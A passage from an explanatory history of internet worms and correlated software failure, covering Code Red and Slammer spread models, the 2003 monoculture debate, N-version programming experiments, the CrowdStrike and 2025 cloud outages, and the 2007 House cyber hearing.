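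With that value, the number of infected machines initially doubles every ln 2 / 1.8 = 0.385 hours, or 23 minutes. Going from 1 per cent to 90 per cent infected means raising the ratio i/(1 − i) from 1/99 to 9, a factor of 891, which takes ln 891 / 1.8 = 3.8 hours. Going from a single machine to 1 per cent of 360,000 takes longer, about four and a half hours. A later account of the same outbreak gives a doubling time of 37 minutes, so K is less certain than the neat curve makes it look. At that slower rate, going from 1 to 90 per cent would take about six hours.

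The model assumes that every infected machine is equally fast and equally able to reach every other, which ignores firewalls, the filters that block unwanted connections. It also assumes nobody installs a patch or switches a machine off during the outbreak. These simplifications are reasonable for one day in July 2001, but less so for a worm that lasts for weeks.

### What patching did

Some infected machines had inaccurate clocks and kept running Code Red after its shutdown time, so it began to spread again on 1 August. This time the fitted K was only 0.7. A worm that probes at random finds victims less often when fewer machines have the flaw, so K falls in proportion to the number of vulnerable machines. The drop from 1.8 to 0.7 implies that owners had fixed about 60 per cent of the vulnerable machines in under two weeks.

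Patching had left fewer machines to infect and slowed the worm's spread through the rest, with a doubling time of 59 minutes instead of 23. In the logistic model, though, i always approaches 1, so slowing the worm saves the remaining machines only if defenders use the extra time. Many owners did not use it. Code Red came back every month and gained strength each time, and the researchers did not know why.

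### Minutes, seconds and months

Code Red spread slowly for reasons an attacker could change. K rises when each copy searches faster and when more computers run the vulnerable program. A worm is also rare for much of an outbreak, and an attacker who prepared before releasing it could skip most of that period. Science News reported in August 2001 that Weaver had run simulations in which a worm reached a million computers in as little as eight minutes. He called it a "Warhol worm", after Andy Warhol's remark about everyone being famous for 15 minutes. The 2002 paper argued that a well-prepared worm could infect nearly every vulnerable machine in tens of seconds.

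Suppose defenders notice a worm when it has infected 1 per cent of vulnerable machines, and they need an hour to act. A worm spreading at Code Red's rate (K = 1.8) would by then have infected about 6 per cent, and defenders who worked quickly could still protect most of the rest. If the worm doubled every few seconds, there would be no uninfected vulnerable machines left to protect. At the time, specialists mostly identified new worms by discussing them on mailing lists, which took hours.

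The three researchers also worried about a worm designed to spread slowly. If it travelled only along connections people were already making, it would produce no burst of unusual traffic. They examined one university's records of KaZaA, a popular file-sharing program, and found that in November 2001 about 5,800 university machines exchanged data with some 9 million different addresses elsewhere. A worm that began on those machines could therefore have reached about 9 million others within a month, and more than 10 million once the newly infected machines spread it further.

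This estimate is weaker than the one for fast worms. It counts addresses, which are not the same as computers, and assumes that one flaw would work on every copy of the program, which would not hold if software were more varied. The researchers based their fast-worm model on a measured outbreak, but for the hidden worm they had only a record of which addresses had been in contact with each other.

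### Slammer

The forecast of a very fast worm came true within six months of publication. Shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, a worm called Slammer began infecting computers running Microsoft's SQL Server database software. Using several sets of network records, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) established in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Their six-person team included all three researchers who had made the 2002 forecast.

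| Outbreak | Early doubling time | Time from 1% to 90% in the logistic model |
|---|---|---|
| Code Red, 19 July 2001 | 23 minutes | 3 hours 46 minutes |
| Code Red, 1 August 2001 | 59 minutes | 9 hours 42 minutes |
| Slammer, 25 January 2003 | 8.5 seconds | 83 seconds |

Slammer fell slightly behind this schedule. Its growth followed the logistic curve closely until its own traffic used up the capacity of parts of the internet. Even so, it reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. The team counted 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour and treated this as a minimum, because mistakes in the worm's code hid some machines from their monitors.

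Slammer contained no instructions to destroy anything, and the harm came from the flood of traffic it generated. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, list cancelled flights, interference with elections, failures in part of Bank of America's cash machine network, and the loss of data-entry terminals at the emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. Later accounts made the damage sound worse. DeMillo and Spafford (2024), in *Grand Challenges in Trustworthy Computing at 20*, write that Slammer disabled half of the internet's root name servers and forced banking, emergency calls and air traffic control offline. The 2003 team, however, found that most companies running the internet's main links remained stable.

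Network operators responded about as well as anyone could have hoped. Within an hour many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic, which was easy to recognise and used a channel that few essential services needed. The filters relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because the worm had already reached almost every machine it could infect. Owners who had installed the patch Microsoft released the previous summer were safe.

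Slammer confirmed the forecast about speed but not about scale. It infected perhaps a fifth as many machines as Code Red, far short of the million that Staniford and his colleagues thought an attacker could take over. Users of less common software had felt safer because attackers saw little point in releasing a worm against 20,000 machines or fewer, since random probes would rarely find a vulnerable one. But a worm as fast as Slammer could infect a group that small in under an hour.

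### Pricing the worst case

Weaver and Paxson then tried to work out how much a country should spend on preventing such attacks. In "A Worst-Case Worm", they estimated that the most damaging worm they considered plausible would cost the United States $50 billion, according to Bekker's *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion* (2004). They assumed the worm would attack services found on most Windows computers and do deliberate damage once inside.

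The total depends heavily on the assumed number of machines and loss per machine. For example, $50 billion is $1,000 for each of 50 million computers, and halving either the loss per computer or the number of computers halves the total. Bekker called the calculation crude, but its assumptions were explicit, unlike those behind most damage figures of the period. The Computing Research Association's *Four Grand Challenges in Trustworthy Computing* (2006) attributed more than $20 billion in damage to MyDoom, a 2004 email worm, and reported that it had infected 300,000 computers. That is about $67,000 per computer, several times what most of them could have cost to replace.

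### The disease-control centre

Staniford and his colleagues proposed six functions for the centre. No government set it up in that form, though Geer was still using the disease-control comparison before Congress in 2007. The closest successor was a research project, the Center for Internet Epidemiology and Defenses. SDSC's *California Scientists Wage Joint War on Internet Plagues* (2004) announced the project, which the National Science Foundation funded with $6.2 million over five years. Paxson was one of the center's leaders. Its final report, reproduced on the grants website Grantome, describes what the researchers achieved by 2012.

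| Function | What the 2002 paper wanted | What people built |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying outbreaks | Automatic sensors across the internet, and several independent ways to pass on reports | Research sensors that could detect an outbreak within seconds |
| Analysing the worm | Experts on call, with a laboratory and special tools | Research systems for running captured programs safely |
| Fighting infections | Devices throughout the network that could receive a description of a worm and block it | A research method for suppressing a worm's search for victims |
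| Anticipating new routes | Tracking which programs were becoming popular and how alike the copies were | Studies of criminal markets and networks of hijacked machines |
| Preparing detectors | Tools that understood each new program's traffic | Fast traffic analysers for busy network links |
| Resisting future threats | Sturdier software, and a body to vet it | Safer default settings, which software companies introduced themselves |

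The researchers built prototypes for much of the list, but they could not create the authority to use them across the whole internet. The 2002 paper had anticipated this problem and asked who would control the blocking devices, who would have to host them, and who would pay if one cut off legitimate traffic. Sensors in the internet's main links also raised questions about privacy. CERT/CC had avoided such disputes in 1988 by only giving advice, but advice was no use against a worm that finished spreading in ten minutes.

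Openness was another difficulty, because a public website would let many specialists contribute during an outbreak, but the attacker could read it too. The paper favoured releasing some information and checking contributions, but acknowledged that the checks could slow the work considerably.

### The goal of ending epidemics by 2014

In November 2003, about fifty specialists met in Virginia to choose long-term goals for security research. Spafford, who had helped fight the 1988 worm, chaired the meeting. The group's leading goal was to eliminate epidemic-style attacks within ten years. They used the term for worms and viruses, spam, and floods of traffic that make a service unavailable.

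The Computing Research Association report took the eradication of smallpox as its model. Success would mean no "naturally occurring" worms or viruses, no more internet-wide disruption, and protection as a standard feature of every new computer. But worms are written by people, who can switch to another method when the old one stops working. The report was more realistic about the obstacles. Developers, network operators and users could all blame one another, and nobody was collecting traffic data for the internet as a whole.

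When the participants reconvened in 2023, many told DeMillo and Spafford that the community had met none of its goals. The participants had expected to end epidemic attacks in five years for $600 million, which the two organisers now call "a woeful underestimate". Georgia Tech's *Pass or Fail?*, an article on the same review, gives this goal a B− because the world had largely avoided global virus outbreaks. The verdicts differ because the goal combined several problems. Fast worms had become rare, but criminals had taken up *ransomware*, programs that lock a victim's files and demand payment, which the 2003 group had barely considered.

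### Why fast worms became rare

In *The End of the Worm Era*, Seltzer (2006) called Sasser, from spring 2004, the last of the great network worms. Attackers had since found equally serious flaws and written programs to exploit them, but none had caused a major outbreak. He mainly credited Service Pack 2, a large Windows XP update that Microsoft released in August 2004. It turned on a firewall by default, which blocked most uninvited connections even if the computer had an unpatched flaw. Cheap home routers had much the same effect.

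There is some evidence for this. In March 2006, only 3 per cent of the infections that Microsoft's removal tool cleaned up were on machines with Service Pack 2, while 63 per cent were on older versions of Windows XP. This is the right kind of comparison, but Seltzer did not say how many computers were in each group, and people who skipped a major update may have been careless in other ways. The timing also fits, because according to CRN's *Symantec*, a report on the security company's measurements, probes from hijacked machines fell sharply in mid-August 2004, as the update came out.

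Microsoft also credited automatic updates and greater public awareness. In eWeek's *Sasser*, a Microsoft official said that recovery took 38 days after the Blaster worm of 2003 but five after Sasser. The company had an interest in reporting an improvement. But Schneier (2005) wrote in *The Zotob Worm* that worms could still exploit six-month-old flaws across large, unpatched parts of the internet.

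A different explanation is attackers' motives. A fast worm alerts security teams worldwide, but a criminal who wants an income needs to keep the machines he has captured. He can combine them into a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers under one operator's control. In *Attack Trends*, Schneier described hackers renting or selling such networks to spammers and using them for extortion. The epidemiology centre's researchers also followed this shift towards crime for profit. They infiltrated one botnet and found that it sent more than 12 million spam messages for each sale of counterfeit medicine, yet could still bring in several million dollars a year. They also found that a handful of banks processed almost all payments for goods advertised by spam, which gave defenders a target unrelated to how fast malware spread.

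If firewalls and updates ended the fast worms, an attacker would now find it hard to cause chaos with one, but if criminals had merely lost interest, the danger would return with the first capable attacker who did not care about being noticed. Conficker, which infected several million Windows computers from late 2008, showed that very large outbreaks were still possible.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

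On 12 May 2017 a worm called WannaCry began encrypting files on Windows computers and demanding a ransom. It exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing, using code that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had published in April. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but WannaCry still infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of the hospital trusts in England. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea.

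The WannaCry worm spread over hours, so people had time to act. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that each copy tried to contact an unregistered web address. He registered it and found that new copies shut down when they got an answer. This stopped most of the damage that day, but it depended on a quirk in the code that the next attacker could leave out.

NotPetya followed on 27 June. The attackers hid it in an update to accounting software that many companies in Ukraine used. Western governments identified them as Russian military officers. Once inside a company, it spread through the same Windows flaw and by using passwords it collected from infected machines, so one unpatched computer could endanger many patched ones. It resembled ransomware, but victims had no practical way to recover their files by paying. It crippled companies including the shipping company Maersk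 and the drug maker Merck, and a White House assessment put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

Both explanations are partly right. Default firewalls kept WannaCry out of most home computers, but large organisations have to allow file sharing between their own machines, and many delay patches to test them first. NotPetya got past the outer defences by arriving in an update, the channel that had done much to protect people from worms. The attackers wanted disruption and had no reason to avoid notice, which fits the explanation from motive. The defences made outbreaks smaller and harder to start, but a good part of the reason for the long quiet period was that few capable attackers wanted an outbreak.

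Neither attack spread across the internet nearly as fast as Slammer, and NotPetya cost about a fifth of the 2004 worst case, although that estimate covered only the United States. The logistic model also assumes that a worm starts with a fixed set of vulnerable machines, which shrinks as owners install the right patch. In June, Page (2026) reported in *You can't patch your way out of it* that researchers had demonstrated a cheap worm that uses AI to make decisions normally left to human hackers. If such a worm can look for a different way into each machine, no single patch will protect a computer from it.

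## The monoculture argument: why identical software fails together

Code Red, Slammer and WannaCry all spread through flaws in Microsoft software. In September 2003, eight months after Slammer, seven security specialists argued in *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) that better patching would not solve this problem while nearly every personal computer ran the same operating system. They called on governments to end the monoculture. Their report became the best-known case for software diversity. Their argument can be tested against later experiments, vulnerability records and outages.

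### The 2003 report

Dan Geer, the lead author, was by then chief technology officer of @Stake, a security consultancy. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had opposed Microsoft during the US government's antitrust case, published the paper. It said the authors had reached their conclusions independently.

Geer and his co-authors thought only two kinds of computer attack could threaten a whole society. One hits a target that is unique and indispensable, such as an airport's flight control system or the computer that handles emergency calls. The other sets off a cascade failure, as a worm does.

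A country can protect its unique targets by concentrating money and trained staff on them, and the authors believed advanced countries had largely done so. Cascades are harder to prevent because they spread among ordinary people's computers. Those computers were becoming more powerful every year, while their owners' average skill was falling as more people came online.

A spare computer usually protects against breakdowns, but a worm can infect the spare too if it has the same vulnerability. The paper concluded that a cascade can be limited only by using several kinds of system with different flaws. It compared this diversity to planting more than one crop so that a single blight cannot destroy the whole harvest.

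They did not expect buyers to diversify by themselves. Windows made up 94 per cent of the operating systems sold to US consumers in 2002. People needed Microsoft Office to exchange documents with other Office users, and Office tied most of them to Windows. Each buyer gained by using the same software as everyone else, while much of the resulting risk fell on society.

"CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" therefore called for governments to rule that no operating system could run on more than 50 per cent of the computers in a critical industry or in government. It also called for Microsoft to offer Office on competing systems and publish the technical details that rivals needed. It argued that splitting Microsoft into an operating system company and an applications company would have little value, because that would create two monopolies.

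@Stake did business with Microsoft. According to InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, Geer was out of a job the day after the report came out. @Stake said it had not approved the report and did not share its "values and opinions". Geer said he lost his job because of the report, but eWeek reported that both companies denied Microsoft was involved.

### What diversity buys

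Suppose all of a country's computers run one platform, and each year there is a 10 per cent chance that someone exploits a flaw that cripples them all. If the country instead divides its computers equally among four platforms, each with an independent 10 per cent annual risk, it loses them all only if all four platforms fail in the same year. The chance of that is 0.1^4, or 0.01 per cent.

Diversity makes a total loss rarer but partial losses more common. The chance that all four platforms survive the year is 0.9^4, about 66 per cent, which leaves a 34 per cent chance of losing at least a quarter of the computers. The expected loss is still 10 per cent of the computers (4 × 0.1 × 25 per cent).

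That exchange is worthwhile only if harm grows faster than the number of machines lost. It often does, because a hospital can send patients elsewhere when a quarter of hospitals are down, but not when all of them are. The four platforms cut the expected harm by about two-thirds if losing twice as many machines does four times the harm, but not at all if it does only twice the harm.

The platforms also have to fail independently. Suppose each still has a 10 per cent risk, but all four share a component that has a 2 per cent chance each year of a flaw that cripples them all. The chance of total loss is then 200 times higher than with independent platforms.

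| Yearly result | One platform | Four independent platforms | Four platforms with a shared component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of losing at least a quarter | 10% | 34% | 30% |
| Chance of losing at least half | 10% | 5.2% | 5.5% |
| Chance of losing everything | 10% | 0.01% | 2.0% |

Adding more platforms would not bring that last figure below 2 per cent, because each would contain the same component. The country would do better to spend the money on finding the component's flaws or replacing it in some platforms.

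### Would a 50 per cent cap stop a worm?

Geer and his co-authors wrote that their cap "would moot monoculture risk". The simplest way to comply would be to run two platforms, each on half the machines. In the example, this reduces the chance of losing every machine from 10 to 1 per cent, but it raises the chance of losing at least half from 10 to 19 per cent, and losing half of a country's hospitals or power companies would still be a serious loss.

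The cap would slow a worm but not stop it. Halving the number of vulnerable machines would halve K, the worm's growth rate in the logistic model. Code Red's early doubling time would have risen from 23 to 46 minutes, and Slammer's from 8.5 to 17 seconds. Both worms would still have infected nearly every machine that was still vulnerable.

An outbreak dies out only if defenders clean or disconnect infected machines faster than those machines infect others. If they deal with a fraction g of the infected machines per hour, the infected share i changes at the rate

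di/dt = K·i·(1 − i) − g·i

This is negative from the start if K is smaller than g. For Code Red to die out with its K halved to 0.9 per hour, owners would have had to deal with the average infected machine within 67 minutes. With Slammer's K halved, they would have had about 25 seconds. If they needed an hour, Slammer would have died out only if there had been about 300 times fewer vulnerable machines, or some 250 worldwide.

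Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, said in a June 2004 debate with Geer that Slammer infected only a tiny fraction of 1 per cent of the machines on the internet, yet its traffic slowed the whole network. He concluded that operating systems would have to be divided "not into two but into millions". On the figures above, a few hundred kinds would have been enough, but no country could maintain even that many.

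The cap would still spare the other half of the machines, and it would make attackers work harder, because a worm would need an exploit for each platform to reach everyone. A skilled attacker could manage this. Nimda, a 2001 worm, already spread in five ways, although all of them were through Microsoft products.

### Monoculture as a threshold

Marcus Ranum, a designer of early firewalls, denied that a monoculture existed. His own Windows computer differed from other people's in its settings, patches, firewall rules and antivirus software, and he thought the same was true of almost everyone's. Geer (2004) replied in his prepared text for the debate, *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security*, that machines do not have to be identical to form a monoculture. They only have to pass a critical level of common vulnerability, "a threshold you may recognize only after you have crossed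 it". In the equation above, they pass it when K exceeds g.

Slammer supports Geer here, because it reached nearly all the vulnerable machines even though their configurations varied widely. But configuration also affects which machines are vulnerable. Schneier had been one of Geer's co-authors, but in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010) he partly accepted Ranum's view. He pointed out that the Storm worm had infected between 1 and 10 million computers out of more than a billion possible victims, because so many of the rest had different defences. Storm relied heavily on tricking people into opening email attachments, so differences between users must explain some of the gap too.

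Geer's refinement makes the argument more accurate but harder to turn into a rule. How far a worm can spread depends on how many machines have the flaw it exploits, and nobody knows that number for a flaw that hasn't been discovered. Anyone can look up a product's market share, but capping it is at best an indirect way to limit how many machines have the same flaw.

Geer worried most about flaws that were not publicly known. Every global outbreak until then had used a publicly known vulnerability, and he asked who knew about the others. He cited the Witty worm, which appeared in March 2004, less than 48 hours after the flaw it exploited was announced, and started from more than a hundred machines at once. He thought its author must have known about the flaw before the announcement. He also assumed that several national laboratories were keeping collections of secret Windows vulnerabilities.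 He was right about at least one government, since WannaCry was later built on an exploit from the US National Security Agency.

Geer also insisted that only implementations can be monocultures. A protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages, and an implementation is a program that follows them. Programs that follow the same protocol can have different flaws. When attackers exploited SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, Geer blamed almost everyone's reliance on a single piece of software to interpret a complicated message format.

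The distinction is useful, but he drew it too sharply. Needham and Schroeder's method of confirming identities had a flaw in the rules themselves, so every program that followed them correctly was open to the attack. Schneier noted that some uniformity of this kind is unavoidable because computers need common protocols to communicate.

### Cost and popularity

Geer expected Charney to object that diversity is expensive, and agreed in advance that it was. Dave Aucsmith of Microsoft had already made that argument in Geer and Aucsmith's *Monoculture* (2003), a pair of short opposing articles. He wrote that an airline standardises its fleet to save on purchase, operation and maintenance, rather than buying many types of aircraft in case a design fault grounds one of them.

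An airline can take that risk partly because its passengers can fly with someone else. If every airline in the world flew the same model, one design fault could stop air travel. A company that standardises keeps the savings but bears only part of the risk, so standardising can make sense for each company and still be bad for the country.

Companies chose to standardise. Continental Airlines considered diversifying after Slammer disrupted its operations. Its head of information security, Andre Gold, explained in eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) that each additional system would have needed its own specialist staff. Windows still had 97 per cent of the desktop market in 2006. Geer accepted that security has to compete with other aims. He wrote in ACM Queue in April 2007, "Security people are never in charge unless an acute embarrassment has occurred" (quoted in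 Schneier, 2007, *Dan Geer on Trade-Offs and Monoculture*).

Diversity can also make each system less safe. Schneier argued in 2010 that one operating system set up by experts is far more secure than two set up by people with less experience. Suppose that spreading the same staff across four platforms raises the yearly risk of each from 10 to 15 per cent. The expected loss rises to 15 per cent of the machines, and the chance of losing at least a quarter of them rises to 48 per cent, but the chance of losing them all is only 0.05 per cent. A government might reasonably insist on four platforms even where a company might have good reason to prefer one.

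Diversity is a better defence against disruption than against theft. Someone trying to shut down a network has to defeat every platform, but a spy looking for a document stored on all of them needs to get into only one. In the original example, using four platforms instead of one raises the spy's chance of success from 10 to 34 per cent.

Michael Gartenberg, an analyst at Jupiter Research, objected that any popular system would attract attackers. He said viruses had plagued Apple's users in the early 1990s, when the company had a double-digit share of the market. Geer did not dispute this, and told InternetNews that an all-Linux monoculture "would be just as bad".

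*On market concentration and cybersecurity risk* (Geer, Jardine and Leverett, 2020) describes a formal model that quantifies the objection. If defences stop 80 per cent of attacks on Windows and none on Apple's system, rational criminals ignore Apple until it has about a sixth of the market. At that share, an attack on the five-sixths of computers running Windows succeeds on a fifth of them, or a sixth of all computers, which is as many as an attack on Apple would reach.

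Minority systems therefore owe part of their good security record to attackers ignoring them, and they would lose that advantage if four systems split the market equally. But each exploit would reach only a quarter as many machines, so criminals working for profit might find many attacks no longer worth the effort. A hostile government could still afford four exploits.

### Do separately written programs fail separately?

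Engineers had tested the assumption of independence long before 2003. In *N-version programming*, several teams write their own versions of the same program without consulting one another, computers run all the versions, and the system uses the majority answer. If each of two versions fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both will fail on one input in a million. Airbus had used two separately written programs to control the wing flaps of its A310 airliner.

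In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system that decided from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all the versions on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six versions never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1 per cent of the inputs.

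Knight and Leveson calculated how often two or more versions should fail together by chance. They multiplied together the values of (1 − p), where p is each version's failure rate, to get the probability that none fails. They then calculated the probability that exactly one fails and subtracted both from 1. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) puts the expected number of joint failures at 127, but Knight and Leveson observed 1,255. Eight versions failed at once on two of the inputs.

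The programmers had made the same mistakes. One task was to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of the points is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot one of these cases. The shared faults the researchers had examined involved students from both universities, so common teaching did not explain them. The researchers suggested one possible reason: some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead people to make mistakes wherever they trained.

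The experiment used one small problem, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that separately written versions may be less reliable than the theory predicted. Supporters of the method still criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it.

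Butler and Finelli pointed out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when lives are at stake, software must be so reliable that no one can confirm by testing that two programs fail independently. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, both would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Checking that directly would take over a million years of running time.

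In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with programs written by AI. They used 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected by chance. Many contained the same geometrical error. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle through all three, which is not always the smallest one that contains them. Programs in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs.

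Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one program caused 10,469 failures, more than half the total for all 48, and two sound programs can easily outvote a bad one. Voting cannot correct an error that two of the three programs share, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

Operating systems differ much more than solutions to the same exercise do. *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, 2013) examined 2,270 vulnerabilities recorded between 1994 and 2011 in 11 server operating systems. Systems from different families, such as Windows and BSD (descended from Berkeley's Unix), had very few flaws in common. Windows 2000 and its successor Windows 2003 had many in common, because Microsoft had reused much of the code. Of the 55 possible pairs of systems, 11 had no recorded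 flaw in common, and 21 had none in common that an attacker could exploit over the network on a server without extra applications.

These results lend some support to Geer's argument, although a count of known flaws cannot show how many undiscovered ones two systems share. Different operating systems may also run the same applications and so share their flaws. Garcia and his colleagues cite an analysis of 2,356 warnings about software of all kinds, which found that 21 per cent of the flaws affected more than one vendor. That is close to the proportion of shared risk in the four-platform example, which was enough to remove most of the protection against total loss. However, most of the shared flaws would not have affected every vendor, so the example assumes a higher risk of total loss than this evidence supports.

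The same records cast doubt on a secondary claim in the 2003 report, which estimated that Microsoft's systems had 15 to 35 times as many flaws as competitors' systems. The report assumed that flaws increase with the square of the amount of code. Garcia and his colleagues counted 495 vulnerabilities in Windows 2000, 444 in Red Hat Linux and 153 in OpenBSD. Researchers may have searched some systems harder than others, but these differences are far smaller than the report estimated.

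### Diversity inside one product

Microsoft found an easier way to make computers differ. In March 2006 it announced that its next operating system, Windows Vista, would place important items at random positions in memory. In the library example, the overlong name has to contain the memory address of the attacker's instructions. The attacker can work out that address in advance only if every copy of the program puts things in the same place.

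If the program can load at any of 256 positions, as Vista's programs could, an exploit written for one position works on about one machine in 256 and usually crashes the program on the others. If a worm cannot try again, its K also falls by a factor of 256. Code Red infections would then have doubled only about every four days, giving owners time to install a patch.

Randomizing the memory layout on each computer avoids most of the expense and extra learning that diversity usually requires, because users still have only one product to buy and learn. It works only against attacks that depend on knowing a memory address, and attackers learned to get around it by first using a second flaw to find the address. It would not have stopped NotPetya from using stolen passwords.

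Geer called Microsoft's decision "total vindication". He told eWeek that in under three years his idea had gone from "something you can get fired for" to a government research priority and a Microsoft product plan. The National Science Foundation had put $750,000 into research on software diversity. But Microsoft had adopted the principle without the remedy, and its market share was as high as ever. Securosis' *Ranum's Right, for the Wrong Reasons* (2010) observed that much of the original argument had rested on Microsoft's poor attitude to security, which had since improved. Better code reduces the 10 per cent risk in the example, but a serious flaw that gets through still affects everyone.

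### Market concentration

By 2020, much of the concern had moved from operating systems to the few companies that store data, host websites and carry traffic for everyone else. Geer, Jardine and Leverett measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and economists consider a market above 2,500 very concentrated. The four equal platforms in the example score exactly 2,500, and the two equal platforms that the 2003 cap would have allowed score 5,000.

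Geer and colleagues calculated risk by multiplying the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds and the harm it does. A large provider attracts attacks that might otherwise have gone to small companies. It is usually better at stopping them, partly because it sees more of them, but it also has to stop many more. If a provider stops 99.9 per cent of attacks, and each attack is independent, its chance of stopping 4,608 in a row is less than 1 per cent. A small company that expects one attack and has a 75 per cent chance of stopping it would be better off relying on this provider only if the provider faced 287 attacks or fewer.

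Assuming that attacks succeed or fail independently overstates the risk. Most attacks on a large provider are copies of one another, and a filter that blocks one copy blocks the rest. According to the paper, the US Defense Department receives 36 million suspicious emails a day. If one in 1,000 succeeded, 36,000 would succeed daily, so "success" must mean something much less serious than taking over the network. Layers of defence also reduce the risk, because an attacker has to get through all of them.

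The evidence on harm is stronger. The median cost of a security incident was $77,200 when it affected one organisation and $999,500 when it affected several. In 2016 an attack on Dyn, which helped users' computers find the internet addresses of its customers' websites, disrupted 69 companies at once, including Netflix and Twitter. If each company had run its own service, each might have been easier to attack, but one company's failure would not have affected the other 68.

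### CrowdStrike and the cloud outages

The largest recent test of the argument was an accident. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers running its Falcon software, which watches for intruders. The file called for 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing one, it read from the wrong part of memory and crashed. Because Falcon runs in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed with it, and many computers crashed again each time they restarted.

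CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft. Staff had to repair many of them by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at $500 million. The insurance analysts Parametrix estimated that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion.

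Three large internet providers failed in the autumn of 2025, also by accident.

| Outage | What went wrong | Duration | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services, 20 October 2025 | Automated software erased the internet addresses of a database service in Virginia | About 15 hours | More than 17 million problem reports from users |
| Microsoft Azure, 29 October 2025 | A faulty configuration change disrupted a service that directs web traffic | About 8 hours | Microsoft 365, Xbox and several airlines |
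| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | A file used to detect automated visitors grew beyond the size its software could handle | About 3 hours for most traffic, nearly 6 in all | A company that handles traffic for about a fifth of websites |

The Amazon failure shows why spare copies are not enough. Amazon ran three copies of the program that updated the addresses, in separate groups of data centres, so that updates could continue if one copy stopped. One copy ran late and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old set because it was out of date, which left no addresses. The flaw was in the design that all three copies followed.

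These cases support the central claim that identical systems fail together, but they do not fit either kind of threat in the 2003 report. In the CrowdStrike failure, each computer crashed separately because one supplier had sent them all the same file. CrowdStrike was not a unique and indispensable target. The crashes were correlated but did not cascade from machine to machine, so slowing the spread of worms would not have prevented them.

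The 50 per cent cap would not have addressed the cause either, because CrowdStrike had less than a fifth of the market for its kind of software and Amazon had about 30 per cent of the cloud market. A cap on Windows would have limited the CrowdStrike outage by luck, since CrowdStrike's software kept working on Apple and Linux machines. Diversity between companies did help. The faulty file did not affect Southwest Airlines, which kept flying while Delta's passengers were stranded.

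A supplier can also limit the damage by sending an update to a few machines first. If CrowdStrike had begun with 1 per cent of the computers it eventually crashed, about 85,000 would have failed before anyone noticed the mistake. The company adopted staged releases afterwards. Staged releases cost much less than maintaining several platforms, but the last customers wait longer for protection, which is dangerous when attackers are already exploiting the flaw the update is meant to fix.

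## The April 2007 hearing: warnings of a national cyber disaster and what became of them

The CrowdStrike and cloud failures were accidents, and engineers had most systems running again within days. On 25 April 2007, four witnesses told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives what a deliberate attack on the whole country might do. Sami Saydjari, the head of a security company, described a national collapse and asked for billions of dollars to prevent one. Dan Geer asked Congress to change how the country measured and shared its risks. James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, thought the danger of collapse was easy to overstate. Douglas Maughan ran security research at the Department of Homeland Security. His budget for the year was $13 million instead of the planned $22.7 million, and it no longer included money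 for internet routing.

### A letter to the president

Saydjari's campaign began on 27 February 2002, when he and more than 50 other specialists wrote to President George W. Bush. The signers listed in Frontline's *A Letter from Concerned Scientists* (2002) include former heads of the CIA and the National Security Agency. Vern Paxson, one of the worm modellers, also signed the letter, as did Marcus Ranum, who later denied that a software monoculture existed. The signers imagined terrorists announcing a series of attacks and then carrying them out, starting with a six-hour power cut in the Pacific Northwest. Every event in the series had already happened on its own, in an accident, an exercise or a real attack.

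An accident shows that a system can fail in a certain way, but an attacker has to cause that failure at a chosen moment, while the system's operators try to stop him, and then repeat it elsewhere. The signers asserted that a small group with a few cheap computers could do this, but gave no evidence.

Their damage estimate was also loose. They started from $12 billion for amateur attacks in 2001, multiplied it by ten because professionals would do more harm, and multiplied by ten again for lost online trade. They did not justify either factor of ten. The result is $1.2 trillion, although they wrote "several hundred billion dollars".

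### Dark Angel

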